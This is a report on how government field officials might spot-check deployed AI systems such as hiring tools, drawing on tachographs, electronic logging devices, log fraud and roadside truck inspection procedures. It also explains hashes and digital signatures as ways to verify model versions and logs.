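# Spot Inspection of Deployed AI Systems by Field Officials

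## Spot inspection without privileged access

In a spot inspection, an official briefly checks a product or system already in use, at a time the operator does not choose. Governments check trucks, restaurant kitchens and petrol pumps this way. Field officials carry out these inspections where the product or system is used. They are government inspectors with general training, not specialists in its design. Artificial intelligence (AI) now sorts job applications, drives cars and answers customers. It is an open question whether field officials could also check such systems without seeing source code or questioning the company's engineers.

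Truck inspections follow a detailed routine, including hand signals that the inspector explains to the driver under guidance from FMCSA, the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. In the *Cross Border Truck Safety Inspection Program*, an older US transport department checklist, the inspector puts chock blocks on the driver's side, makes sure the engine is off and looks at the driver for signs of fatigue or illness. The inspector then asks where the trip began, where it ends, what the load is, and where the driver last stopped and bought fuel. The inspector collects the licence, the shipping papers, the record of duty status, which is the driver's log of hours, and receipts that help verify the log. For example, a fuel receipt from Indiana would contradict a log that has the driver asleep in Ohio at the time. The inspector then checks the vehicle, including its brakes, steering, suspension,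 tires and lights. According to FreightWaves' *What a Level 1 Inspection Looks Like (And How to Pass)*, the most thorough version has 37 steps. An inspector who finds a serious fault can order the truck or the driver to go no further.

Suppose the same official visits a company that screens job applicants with AI. A recruiter opens a web page that lists applicants' names, each with a score from 0 to 100. One applicant was rejected with a score of 41, and the cut-off is 60. The official cannot tell from the screen whether that score is fair or faulty. The software runs on the vendor's servers, so the recruiter does not know which version produced the score and can offer only a contract and last year's test report. The official enters the same invented résumé twice and gets 58 the first time, below the cut-off, and 61 the second time, above it.

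European Union (EU) law calls the vendor the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. It calls the employer the deployer, meaning the company that uses the system in its work. An official who visits a deployer usually can't learn there how the system works, because the provider has that information.

A spot inspection is also much more limited than the other checks a product may go through. Before a sale, an authority may test and approve the design (type approval), or the maker may declare that the product meets the rules (self-certification). Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, independent "notified bodies" assess some high-risk systems beforehand, and national market surveillance authorities check systems once they are on the market (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). An audit is a systematic evaluation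 against criteria set in advance, often done by specialists over weeks. An accident investigation starts from a known harm and works back to its cause. The field official has perhaps an hour and no known harm to start from. That leaves time to check whether this is the product the maker declared, whether its records are in order, and whether anything is plainly wrong.

### What an official can use

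Privileged access means access that ordinary users lack, whether to a model's weights (the numbers, often billions, that are set during training and determine its behaviour), source code, training data, internal records or developers. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the computer scientists Cen and Alur (2024) examined the kinds of access an auditor might have and what the auditor could prove with each. They rated privileged access less highly than one might expect.

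An auditor can check training data for groups that are missing or over-represented. But developers can build many models from the same data by choosing different settings, and those models may differ in accuracy and fairness. Inspecting the training procedure also leaves the auditor unsure how the final model behaves, though it can expose bad decisions. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional posts. Cen and Alur suggest that an early audit might have made the company justify that choice, which became public only in 2021, through a whistleblower. An auditor could also inspect the model's "skeleton", its architecture without the weights. This could show that a hiring tool sorts résumés by job category, scores them, and then applies a cut-off. The auditor still could not tell what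 score a given person would get.

Only access to the trained model lets an auditor examine the system that applicants actually deal with, and this access has several levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. A higher level also shows the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs, and a still higher level lets the auditor see the weights. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component as well. They conclude that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, but concede that it cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Researchers disagree about how much else it misses.

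A field official without privileged access has the system's outputs, the records the law requires the operator to show, and the operator's answers to standard questions. A truck driver's log isn't public either, but it is useful at the roadside because the law has already fixed what it must contain and who may ask for it, so nobody has to negotiate. For a hiring tool, the equivalent might be a log that the system writes as it runs, recording each score, the time and the model version. The standard questions are the same for every maker's product: what system this is, who provides it, when it last changed and whether logging is on. Officials can rely on the answers only to the extent that they can check them.

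### Why AI is harder to check than a brake

An inspector can see a worn brake lining and measure it against a minimum thickness, but bias in a hiring tool lies in a pattern across many decisions. New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, requires auditors to calculate an "impact ratio", the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most. If a tool passes 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.6, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a hundred. If it passes 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the ratio is still 0.6, but it is weak evidence of bias because chance often produces gaps that wide. An official who looks at a dozen applications on a screen has similarly weak evidence. The necessary data may not exist either. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules bar auditors from inferring an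 applicant's race or sex, so people who did not state them are left out of the calculation.

Outputs can also vary when the input stays the same, because many AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, choose outputs partly at random. The same résumé might score 58 on one test and 61 on the next, so the official has to repeat the test and know how much variation is normal before drawing conclusions about the tool.

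A truck's brakes are at the roadside with the truck, but a model that scores applicants often runs on another company's machines, possibly in another country, and the deployer may have no more access to it than the official does. The provider can also replace the model overnight, or change the written instructions that steer it, without anyone at the deployer noticing. Brakes that pass inspection will very probably still pass an hour later, but a test of an AI system describes only the system as it was when tested.

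Regulators have long complained about this. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, cites a joint statement by federal enforcement agencies that the workings of many automated systems are unclear, in some cases "even [to] the developer of the tool". It also quotes the researcher Alex Engler, who says many agencies lack both the technical ability to audit such systems and the authority to make companies keep the data, code and models.

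AI systems are in one respect easier to inspect than people. To test a firm's human recruiters for discrimination, an auditor would have to gather them, give them applications and trust them to decide as they normally would. With an AI tool, the auditor can score the same résumé a thousand times, changing only the name. The results reflect the tool's behaviour in practice only if the system the official tests is the one that scores real applicants, and the official needs some way to establish that. Cen and Alur's description of such results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behaviour therefore seems too strong.

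### Hashes and digital signatures

Two tools from cryptography help with this. The first is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns any file, from a single word to an entire model, into a string of 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter gives a completely different hash, which begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with that hash.

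An official who has the hash of an approved model could therefore compare it with the hash of the model on a deployer's machine, without being able to read either model. Hashes can also reveal changes to logs. If the employer sends a regulator the hash of its log every evening, and someone later changes a 41 to a 61, the log will no longer match the hash. Engineers often also include the hash of each entry in the next one, so that changing an old entry changes every hash after it. Such a log is tamper-evident, meaning that others can detect a later change, though the method does not prevent one. The method cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. A matching hash also does not prove that the file on the disk is the program now running, which is harder to establish.

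The second tool, the digital signature, ties a file to whoever holds a secret number, called the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. RSA, a long-established signature method, works even with numbers small enough for a pocket calculator. Suppose a provider publishes the numbers 3 and 33, keeps 7 secret, and has a document whose hash is 4.

- To sign, the provider raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature.
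- To check, the official raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the document's hash, so the signature is good.

If someone had altered the document so that its hash was 5, the check would have failed. These numbers are too small to be secure, because anyone can see that 33 is 3 times 11 and work out the secret number 7 from that. Real RSA keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits, and no one has publicly factored one that large.

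A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file. It does not show that the file's contents are true, and anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures. The signature is similar to a stamp on a certificate, except that it will fail verification if copied onto a different document.

### Who checks AI systems now

As of December 2026, no authority in the EU, Germany, Spain or New York City appears to run routine spot checks of AI systems in general. China comes closest. On 6 December, the cybersecurity bureau of its Ministry of Public Security announced that local police cyber units had inspected registered AI models and services across the country during the year, according to *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026). More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with how they sourced, labelled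 or used training data, and over 200 services had failed to implement the cybersecurity protection scheme. The bureau did not say how many companies the police had inspected, so the 200 cannot be converted into a failure rate. These inspections also differed from roadside spot checks, because the inspectors came from specialist units and it is hard to see how they could have judged the labelling of training data without privileged access.

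China's internet regulator works more from the outside. In April it began a four-month campaign covering false and harmful content as well as the registration and safety review of large models, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). By July the regulator had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) and other AI products. The notice in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) describes the local methods. Beijing combined companies' own checks with routine patrols, technical screening and following up tips, and Guangdong added manual review and on-site supervision. The routine patrols are probably the closest equivalent anywhere to a traffic officer's beat. Much of what the campaign caught, however, was content such as vulgar images, which an official can recognize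 on a screen, whereas a skewed score can't be recognized that way. The September figures in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) cover 5.61 million deleted items and some 2,400 websites and apps, for offences involving false information, impersonation, vulgarity and harm to minors.

Part of the gap in Europe is due to timing. Enforcement of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The authorities already exist, and the European Commission says their legal powers extend to remote monitoring and source code. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, lists inspection among its functions. The Commission, which supervises the largest models itself, had 36 people in its evaluation unit when its powers took effect,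 according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Its first formal step, in late August, was to send providers written questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring, Heaton (2026) reports in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*.

Germany offers the sharpest contrast between inspecting electronic devices and inspecting AI, because one agency is responsible for both. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, took on AI on 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Market surveillance* page says the work involves checking samples of AI products and their technical documents, and following up complaints. There is no count of these checks yet, but the agency has done the same work for electronic devices for years. Its *Statistik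 Marktüberwachung 2025* (2026) reports that staff checked 2,131 types of device in German shops in a single year, some of them with measuring instruments, and issued 684 demands to fix defects and 23 sales bans.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, covers the kind of tool in the imagined visit. It forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the audit is public. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public summary they could find up to November 2024 and found 44, which covered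 about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Some of those companies may not fall under the law, but an official who wanted to compare a tool with its published audit would often have found none.

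## Recorders of drivers' hours, 1950s to 2026

Since the 1950s, governments have required trucks to carry machines that record drivers' hours, because tired drivers cause crashes and a driver's own account of the day is hard to check. A West German law of December 1952 required commercial vehicles over 7.5 tonnes to have a tachograph, which records the vehicle's speed, its distance and what the driver is doing. By the end of September 1986, tachographs were compulsory throughout the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. They are a useful precedent for AI because they automatically produce logs for inspectors to read, and because drivers, employers and, lately, software companies have found ways to falsify such logs.

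The original tachograph recorded on a paper disc that was coated in white wax and turned once every 24 hours. Styluses scratched three traces through the wax to the black surface beneath. The outer trace showed speed, and the middle one showed whether the driver was driving, doing other work, waiting or resting. The inner trace was a zigzag that changed direction every 5 kilometres. An officer who counted 20 complete Vs knew the truck had covered 200 kilometres, and could compare that with the odometer readings the driver had written in the centre of the disc.

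Cheating was just as simple. Drivers blocked the stylus arm with foam, cut the power with a blown fuse, or changed discs during the day and threw one away. Some filled in a second disc under another name, so that a trip too long for one driver seemed to have two. This trick, called ghosting, reappeared decades later in American software.

### The digital tachograph

Since 1 May 2006, new trucks in the EU have had to carry a digital tachograph. Its main part is the vehicle unit, a recorder in the cab with a clock, a memory, a printer and two slots for smart cards. A sensor on the gearbox sends electrical pulses to the unit as the output shaft turns, and the unit converts them into distance using the number of pulses per kilometre, which a workshop sets for each truck. At 8,000 pulses per kilometre, 640,000 pulses in an hour mean an average speed of 80 km/h.

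The workshop also pairs the sensor with the unit electronically, and the two then exchange encrypted data. Someone who cuts into the cable to feed the unit fewer pulses cannot imitate the sensor without its encryption keys.

Four kinds of card determine who can do what:

- The driver card identifies the driver and keeps a copy of that person's activity, so the record follows the driver from truck to truck.
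- The workshop card lets an approved technician install and calibrate the tachograph.
- The company card lets an employer download its drivers' data and lock it, so that a later owner of the truck cannot read it.
- The control card belongs to police and transport inspectors. It overrides the company locks.

No card lets its holder change a driving period once the unit has stored it. Drivers choose between rest, availability and other work when the truck is stopped, but the unit switches to driving automatically when the wheels turn.

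At an inspection, the officer inserts the control card and either prints the record or downloads it to a computer. The vehicle unit signs its data with a private key, and the driver card signs its own copy the same way. A European root authority certifies each country's key, and the countries certify the keys in individual cards and units. A Polish officer can therefore verify data from a Spanish driver's card without contacting Spain.

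A national authority must type-approve the equipment, and the manufacturer must obtain separate certificates for the unit's functions, security and ability to work with other makers' equipment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/502* (2018) requires each separate component to carry a plate with its serial number and type-approval mark, which an officer can check by eye.

The same regulation required trucks registered for the first time from 15 June 2019 to have a "smart" tachograph with a satellite receiver. The unit stores the truck's position at the start and end of each working day and after every three hours of accumulated driving, and it must have room for at least a year of these positions. It also stores the truck's speed for every second of at least the last 24 hours of movement. If its clock differs from satellite time by more than a minute, it records the conflict and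 corrects the clock, so setting the clock back to gain an hour leaves a record.

### Magnets on the gearbox

Encryption protects the pulses only after the sensor has produced them. A strong magnet next to the sensor can stop it from detecting the turning shaft. The unit then receives no pulses and records a rest while the truck is travelling at 80 km/h. The download will still carry a valid signature, even though the record is false.

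The EU updated its tachograph rules in 2009, partly to prevent fraud, according to *Proof of Concept (PoC) of the remote interrogation for the smart tachograph* (2017), a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Under the new rules, sensors had to either withstand magnetic fields or make the tachograph unit record a fault when exposed to one. The unit also had to check the sensor's data against a second, independent source of data on the truck's movement.

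In a smart tachograph, the satellite receiver can be that second source of motion data. If the satellite positions show the truck moving while the gearbox sensor shows it parked, the unit records a "vehicle motion conflict". A driver with a magnet would now have to falsify the satellite signal too, and blocking the signal is also recorded. These changes make magnet fraud harder to hide, but the truck can still be driven. Someone has to look at the recorded conflict, and officers can't pull over every truck to do so.

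### Reading a truck as it passes

Smart tachographs therefore have a short-range radio that officers can query while the truck is moving. The technical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), and the exchange works as follows:

1. Every 60 seconds, the vehicle unit prepares a small encrypted package of data and passes it to a radio module with an antenna at the windscreen.
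2. The officer inserts a smart card into a reader, which authorises the reader to decrypt the data.
3. The officer aims the reader at the centre of the windscreen, from the roadside or from a patrol car, and the reader requests the data over a 5.8 GHz link.
4. The reader verifies and decrypts the package, then displays the results. The officer decides whether to stop the truck or have a colleague stop it.

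The link must work more than 99% of the time in workshop tests at distances of 2 to 10 metres. Covering or disconnecting the antenna is itself an offence.

The first smart version sends 19 items. Six can indicate tampering: attempted security breaches, power interruptions, sensor faults, motion data errors, motion conflicts and clock adjustments. Four concern cards, such as driving without a valid card or inserting one while the truck is moving. The rest are the registration plate, any recent speeding, the current speed and activity, whether a second driver's card is present, the dates of installation and of the last two calibrations, and the time of the latest update.

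Some of these items are more useful when the officer can compare them with what he or she sees. If a truck passes at 80 km/h on an open motorway and the reader shows a current speed of zero, the officer has good reason to suspect a magnet. The same reading could come from a truck that has just left a lay-by, because the data may be up to a minute old.

Even so, the regulation describes remote reading as "only [...] a pre-filter" for choosing vehicles to inspect. Much of this caution is due to the limits of the data. A power interruption may mean tampering or a flat battery, and a sensor fault may have nothing to do with tampering. The data also leaves out the driver's identity, to protect privacy, so the officer doesn't know who may have committed an offence. Officers may use the data only to decide which vehicles to stop, and authorities must destroy it afterwards. The underlying EU law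 of 2014 also rules out automatic fines based on remote readings.

The second version of the smart tachograph sends 25 items. According to trans.info's *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries* (2024), the additions include the time of the last authenticated position and the driver's continuous, daily, weekly and two-weekly driving times. EU rules require a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, and an officer can now see from outside the vehicle whether the driver has exceeded that limit. The first version mostly gave signs of tampering with the recorder, whereas the second can directly show a breach of the hours rules.

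EU countries had until 19 August 2024 to equip their inspectors with readers. The Netherlands and Poland had started using them in 2021, Germany, Denmark and Britain (by then outside the EU) in 2022, and Belgium, France and Italy in 2023. When the deadline arrived, trans.info found that police in Catalonia had eight devices, Finland had about one per control station, the Hungarian police had none, and Lithuania expected its first early the next year. Italy has also mounted readers permanently beside motorways, including the A1 near Fiorenzuola and the A14 near Rimini (trans.info, *Italian police monitor smart tachographs with permanent remote systems*). Patrols there stop only the trucks the system flags.

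### The American logging device

The United States moved to electronic records later and gave private companies much more control over them. FMCSA, the federal truck safety agency, issued a rule on electronic recorders in April 2010, but an appeals court struck it down in August 2011. FMCSA's revised proposal, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2014), introduced the term "electronic logging device", or ELD. The final rule, published under the same title in 2015, sets out what the devices must record automatically, how drivers may edit their records and how the data reach an officer. Most interstate truck drivers have had to use an ELD since December 2017.

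An electronic logging device (ELD) connects to the truck's engine and records when the engine starts, when the truck moves and how far it goes. Many ELDs are apps on a phone or tablet that connect to a small adapter in the truck and keep a copy of the log on the provider's servers. The log shows whether the driver has kept to the federal limits, which for freight are 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window, followed by 10 hours off duty.

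American rules allow edits that a European tachograph would not. A trucking company can propose a correction to a driver's log, with a note explaining it, and the driver must confirm it. The device must keep the original entry. Nobody may shorten automatically recorded driving time, but two drivers who share a truck may reassign it between them if the device credited it to the wrong person.

At the roadside, the officer asks the driver to send the log. Depending on the device, the log goes over the internet to a government system or directly to the officer by USB or Bluetooth. The officer can also read it on the screen or a printout. According to a Department of Transportation privacy notice, the government system lets officials assess the files at the roadside and also supports removing devices from FMCSA's list. The file is useful only if it matches what the truck did. With an internet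 transfer, the provider's software assembles the file, so a dishonest provider can falsify it before the officer sees it.

ELD providers self-certify their devices, and FMCSA adds the devices to a public list. In *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (Lockridge, 2025), the consultant Brandon Wiseman says that FMCSA had not tested the hardware or validated the software before listing a device. Canada requires approved third parties to verify the devices.

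### The Williamsburg crash

On 16 December 2022, a truck on Interstate 64 near Williamsburg, Virginia, ran into the back of a bus. The bus was travelling in the right lane at 20 to 25 miles per hour. The truck was travelling at 65 to 70 with cruise control on, and its driver neither braked nor steered away. Three people on the bus died, and nine others on board and the truck driver suffered serious injuries.

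The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, concluded that the driver was fatigued from driving too long with too little opportunity to sleep. According to the board's summary (NTSB, 2024), the carrier, Triton Logistics, had created fictitious driver accounts in its logging system that let its drivers exceed the legal hours. The board also found that the bus's low speed made the crash more severe.

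The log for that day showed two drivers sharing the truck, but investigators found no evidence that the second one had been there. Lockridge reports that the driver told them he was to stop when he ran out of hours and call the carrier's hours-of-service department. Staff there would log him out and log in another driver so that he could keep driving. This was similar to the earlier practice of ghosting, but an office could now do it remotely and the driver had no second disc to hide. A later FMCSA review found other such cases.

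The board recommended that FMCSA make it harder to create fake accounts. It also wanted providers to keep a separate audit log with the date, time and editor of each driver login and each change to licence numbers or the list of active drivers. This log would probably have exposed Triton's method, because the same office would have appeared repeatedly as the editor. It would be less useful against a dishonest provider, because the provider would also write the audit log.

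Transport Topics' *FMCSA Targets Falsified ELD Records in New Approach* reports that the agency then began exploring technical requirements aimed at ghost drivers and multiple accounts, and called the fraud a "moving target". ELD providers soon became the main concern.

### Edits for $30 a week

Some companies openly sell changes to drivers' logs. In Overdrive's *ELD tampering*, a dispatcher asks a firm that advertises its service on Facebook at $30 a week whether it can help a driver who has used up his 11 and 14 hours and needs one more. The firm answers, "Yes, totally." A representative of another company first told Overdrive that the company could add driving time after a driver had run out, but later insisted that all its edits were legal.

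These services depend on access to the provider's system. Danielle Chaffin of Revenova, a transport software company, wrote in an article quoted by Lockridge that technical teams can "reset" logs on demand while keeping a clean digital trail. Zach Meiborg, who owns a trucking business, describes carriers that connect overnight, often from abroad, and make it appear that someone else drove part of the route. Both work in the industry and want stricter rules, but roadside inspectors describe the same practice.

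On 1 December 2025 (the date given in *FMCSA Set to Strengthen ELD Certification Process*, by the law firm Amundsen Davis), FMCSA announced an overhaul of how it vets devices. Staff now check the provider's contact details, the technical specifications and pictures of the device. They also compare each application with active, inactive and revoked devices, to catch providers who re-register a banned product under a new name. The agency then approves the application, asks for more information, reviews it further or rejects it. But it still does not test the devices, which providers certify themselves. Wiseman calls the agency's role "procedural rather than technical".

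FMCSA has meanwhile removed devices from its list in growing numbers:

- It revoked 38 devices in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026). The last four went on 30 December, for failing to meet the minimum technical requirements, the agency's own notice says (FMCSA (2025)).
- It removed another 27 between January and early March 2026.
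- By July 2026, revocations since the start of 2025 had reached 90, Commercial Carrier Journal reports. One device in the July batch, PremierRide Logs, had already been through a revocation and a reinstatement.
- On 12 November 2026 it removed 133 at once, the most ever. It revoked 121 of these, and the providers withdrew the other 12.

A revocation does not prove fraud, since a device can also fail on technical grounds and return to the list once the provider has fixed it. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device Lisst* (Lockridge, 2026) reports more serious allegations from November. The agency said that some providers let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time and invent rest periods while the truck was on the road. Others allegedly uploaded falsified logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles per hour to make the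 driving time look shorter. A 520-mile trip takes eight hours at 65 miles per hour but four at 130, which would give the driver four extra hours on paper. *Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) includes a photograph of a driver in a parked truck showing the head of FMCSA how a provider can reset a driver's hours.

Carriers have 60 days to replace a revoked device. After that, an officer can order a driver who still uses one off the road, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026). The provider may be back sooner, since Meiborg says that banned providers copy their code and start a new company the following week. *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (Wilkens, 2026) gives this some support. It reports that researchers at the National Motor Freight Traffic Association, an industry body, believe dozens of registered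 devices may run on the same few software platforms. If so, revoking one product leaves the same weaknesses in many others. The device list is organised by product name, so an officer who checks a name against it learns little about the underlying software.

Much of the industry now wants to end self-certification. The American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main carriers' group, and the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which brings together roadside inspectors, both call for third-party certification, according to Transport Topics' *ATA, CVSA Call for Third-Party ELD Certification*. *Trucking issues blueprint for increasing industry fairness* reports a similar demand for independent testing on the Canadian model. In June 2026 the industry also backed the GHOSTRUCK Act, a bill against ELD fraud, according to *Trucking industry supports GHOSTRUCK Act to crack down on ELD fraud*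 (Guthrie, 2026).

ATA published its own plan in November. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the plan combines independent certification with better fraud detection and closer oversight of providers. The plan also asks for repeated reviews of certified devices as the technology changes, according to *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (FleetOwner, 2026). The same article cites a forthcoming CVSA report that found a 56% higher crash rate among fleets cited for ELD tampering. This suggests that when an officer finds a false log, the carrier is worth inspecting more closely, though it doesn't show how many crashes tampering causes, because a fleet that falsifies its logs may also neglect its brakes.

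### What an officer can detect

Many false logs are still fairly easy to spot. Heavy Duty Trucking reports on a CVSA bulletin, effective 1 April 2026, that tells inspectors how to handle altered logs. Inspectors usually find traditional violations easier to catch than altered logs. Examples include a driver who never logged in or who recorded a working trip as personal use of the truck. If the log shows a co-driver driving an hour ago but only one person is in the cab, the officer has reason to question it. An officer can also find impossible speeds by dividing the distance by the time.

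Tampering by the provider is much harder to find. "Tampered ELDs usually look perfect," says Jeremy Disbrow, a roadside inspection specialist at CVSA whom Lockridge quoted in 2025. He adds that in many cases the provider also alters the shipping papers and other documents to match. A fuel receipt from Indiana can contradict a log that places the truck in Ohio, but if the receipt may also be forged, an officer would need evidence from someone with no stake in the log, such as a toll operator or a weigh station. Collecting that evidence takes longer than most roadside stops allow.

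A European officer has more to work with, since the data carry signatures from the truck and the driver's card, and the unit automatically records many attempts at manipulation. But the tachograph identifies only the card, so a driver who borrows a colleague's card can appear as two people. It also can't detect whether the driver of a parked truck is asleep or unloading pallets, because the driver selects the activity. Its speed readings depend on the workshop's calibration. If a dishonest technician enters 8,800 pulses per kilometre for a truck that produces 8,000, the unit shows 73 km/h when the truck is doing 80. The record still has a valid signature, but an officer can detect the error by checking the truck's speed with a radar gun.

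### Who makes, certifies and edits the record

Private companies make the recorders in both Europe and the United States. The important difference is that an American provider can also certify its own device, store the log and change it from an office that officers never visit. In Europe, an authority approves the design, a workshop calibrates the unit, and the original record stays in the truck and on the driver's card, where neither the maker nor the employer can rewrite it. To hide an offence, a driver usually has to physically interfere with the equipment in the truck, which tends to leave traces.

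Third-party certification would fix only part of this. A laboratory can confirm that a device behaves properly on the day of the test, but the provider can change the software on its servers the next day. The audit log that the safety board wants has a similar weakness if only the provider holds it. The log would be more convincing if providers had to send FMCSA a hash of every log each hour, which would expose later edits. A provider could still falsify a log before sending the hash, but it would have to do so almost immediately, before it knew whether an officer would stop the truck.

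The hiring tool in the imagined inspection resembles the American device much more than the tachograph. Its provider makes the software, runs it on its own servers and would normally keep the log there too. Copying Europe's type approval would be hard because the tachograph is hardware with a normal working life of 15 years, while a provider can replace an AI model overnight. However often the model changes, someone other than the provider could still hold a copy of the log, or at least its hashes.

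## Roadside truck inspections, 1980s to 2026

Officers in the United States, Canada and Mexico follow a common procedure for roadside truck inspections, and the driver's log is only one part of what they check. Before the early 1980s, each state and province enforced its own rules in its own way. State and provincial officials then formed the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which now writes the procedure, decides which faults should take a truck off the road and approves inspectors' training.

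*Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?* (Liang, 2023) reports about 7,000 certified inspectors in the United States and about 3.5 million inspections a year, or roughly 500 per inspector. Most of these inspectors work for the states. CVSA's *Inspections* puts the annual total for North America at about 4 million inspections.

### Eight levels of inspection

CVSA's *All Inspection Levels* lists eight kinds of inspection:

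| Level | What the inspector checks |
|---|---|
| I | The driver, the papers and the whole vehicle, including its underside |
| II | The same, but only the parts an inspector can check without getting under the vehicle |
| III | The driver's papers and log, and the carrier's status |
| IV | One particular item, usually for a study |
| V | The vehicle as in Level I, with no driver present |
| VI | Certain radioactive shipments |
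| VII | Vehicles in local programmes, such as school buses and taxis |
| VIII | Electronic records, read wirelessly while the truck is moving |

The inspection level shows later readers how much the inspector examined. Under CVSA's *Operational Policy 5* (2024), an inspector who cannot inspect more than 20% of the brakes must record a Level II inspection instead of a Level I. Officials who check AI systems could use a similar scale. One level could cover visits in which the official only confirmed the model's version and looked at the log, and another could cover visits in which the official also tested the outputs. Nobody could then present the first kind of visit as the second.

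Level VIII is the inspection level closest to what an official might do with software. The truck must transmit its position, the driver's identity and licence status, the current log, the registration, the carrier's operating authority and any federal out-of-service orders. If a required item is missing, the inspection does not count as complete. Unlike a remote tachograph reading in Europe, a Level VIII check counts as an inspection by itself. However, it cannot detect a bald tire or a log that someone falsified at the source.

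### How officers choose trucks

When a weigh station is open, every truck must drive in unless an electronic bypass service has cleared it. Inspectors watch each truck as it crosses the scale and pull aside those with visible faults. Software also directs inspectors to carriers with poor safety records or no inspection in the past 12 months. *Roadside Inspections and Traffic Enforcement Model* (Situmorang, 2024) lists the software's three ratings as "pass", "optional" and "inspect".

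Andrew Balthrop, an economist at the University of Arkansas, says in FreightWaves' *The ‘ingenious strategy’ behind most truckers’ least favorite week of the year* that the software also flags some trucks at random. Officers can raise the selection rate, and lower it if trucks begin to queue. A full inspection takes about half an hour on average.

Because officers look for bad trucks, the share that fails is a poor measure of the condition of trucks in general. The method also depends on knowing who the carriers are. Interstate carriers have a federal number that links their inspections and crashes, so an officer in Ohio can see a carrier's record in Texas. An agency that wanted to choose employers this way would first need a list of those that use AI hiring tools.

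### The out-of-service criteria

An out-of-service order forbids a truck or driver to continue until a serious fault is corrected. Inspectors issue these orders according to written limits, so they rarely have to judge how dangerous a truck is overall. For example, a truck goes out of service if 20% or more of its brakes are defective. A five-axle truck and trailer has ten brakes, so two defective ones are enough, while a single defective brake is a violation and the carrier must repair it later. Two tires with less than 1/32 of an inch (0.8 mm) of tread also put a truck out of service, as do three missing fasteners on one wheel.

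CVSA also prohibits some obvious ways around an order. A driver cannot replace missing wheel fasteners with fasteners from another wheel, because that creates a new violation. With a few exceptions, the driver also cannot drive the truck to a repair shop. If several faults together led to the order, the carrier must repair all of them. For example, if the order was based on two defective brakes, the inspector cannot release the truck after only one is repaired, even though that would bring it back under 20%.

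Some limits for AI could be just as plain. An official could suspend a hiring tool if it had no log for the past day, or if the model's hash did not match the one its provider declared. A limit on bias would be much harder to apply, because a dozen applications are too few to measure it. Parking a truck delays one load, but suspending a model that a thousand employers use would stop hiring at all of them, so a legislature might not want to give that power to one official on a short visit.

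### The decal

A vehicle that passes a Level I or Level V inspection without a fault in any critical item, such as brakes, tires or steering, gets a decal. This standard is stricter than the one for staying on the road, so a truck with one headlamp out can usually drive on but gets no decal. A truck with a clearance lamp out has a violation but still qualifies for a decal, because clearance lamps are not on the critical list.

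The decal is valid for the month of issue and the next two, so one issued on 28 July expires on 30 September. Its colour shows the quarter, and the inspector cuts off both upper corners in the first month of the quarter, one in the second and none in the third, so an officer can tell its age at a glance. The decal covers only the vehicle, so a truck can receive one on the same day that an inspector orders its driver off the road.

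Inspectors generally don't re-inspect trucks with a valid decal, but CVSA allows them to do so if they notice a critical fault, or for a special study, a quality check on earlier inspections, or a random sample that tests whether a region's out-of-service rate is accurate. Without that sample, CVSA would have no good way to know how many defective trucks carried decals.

A three-month decal works for trucks because brakes and tires usually wear slowly. For an AI system, three months would be far too long unless the decal applied to one version of the model and its instructions, and lapsed when either changed. The decal could list hashes of both for the next official to compare with the deployed system.

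### Roadcheck 2026

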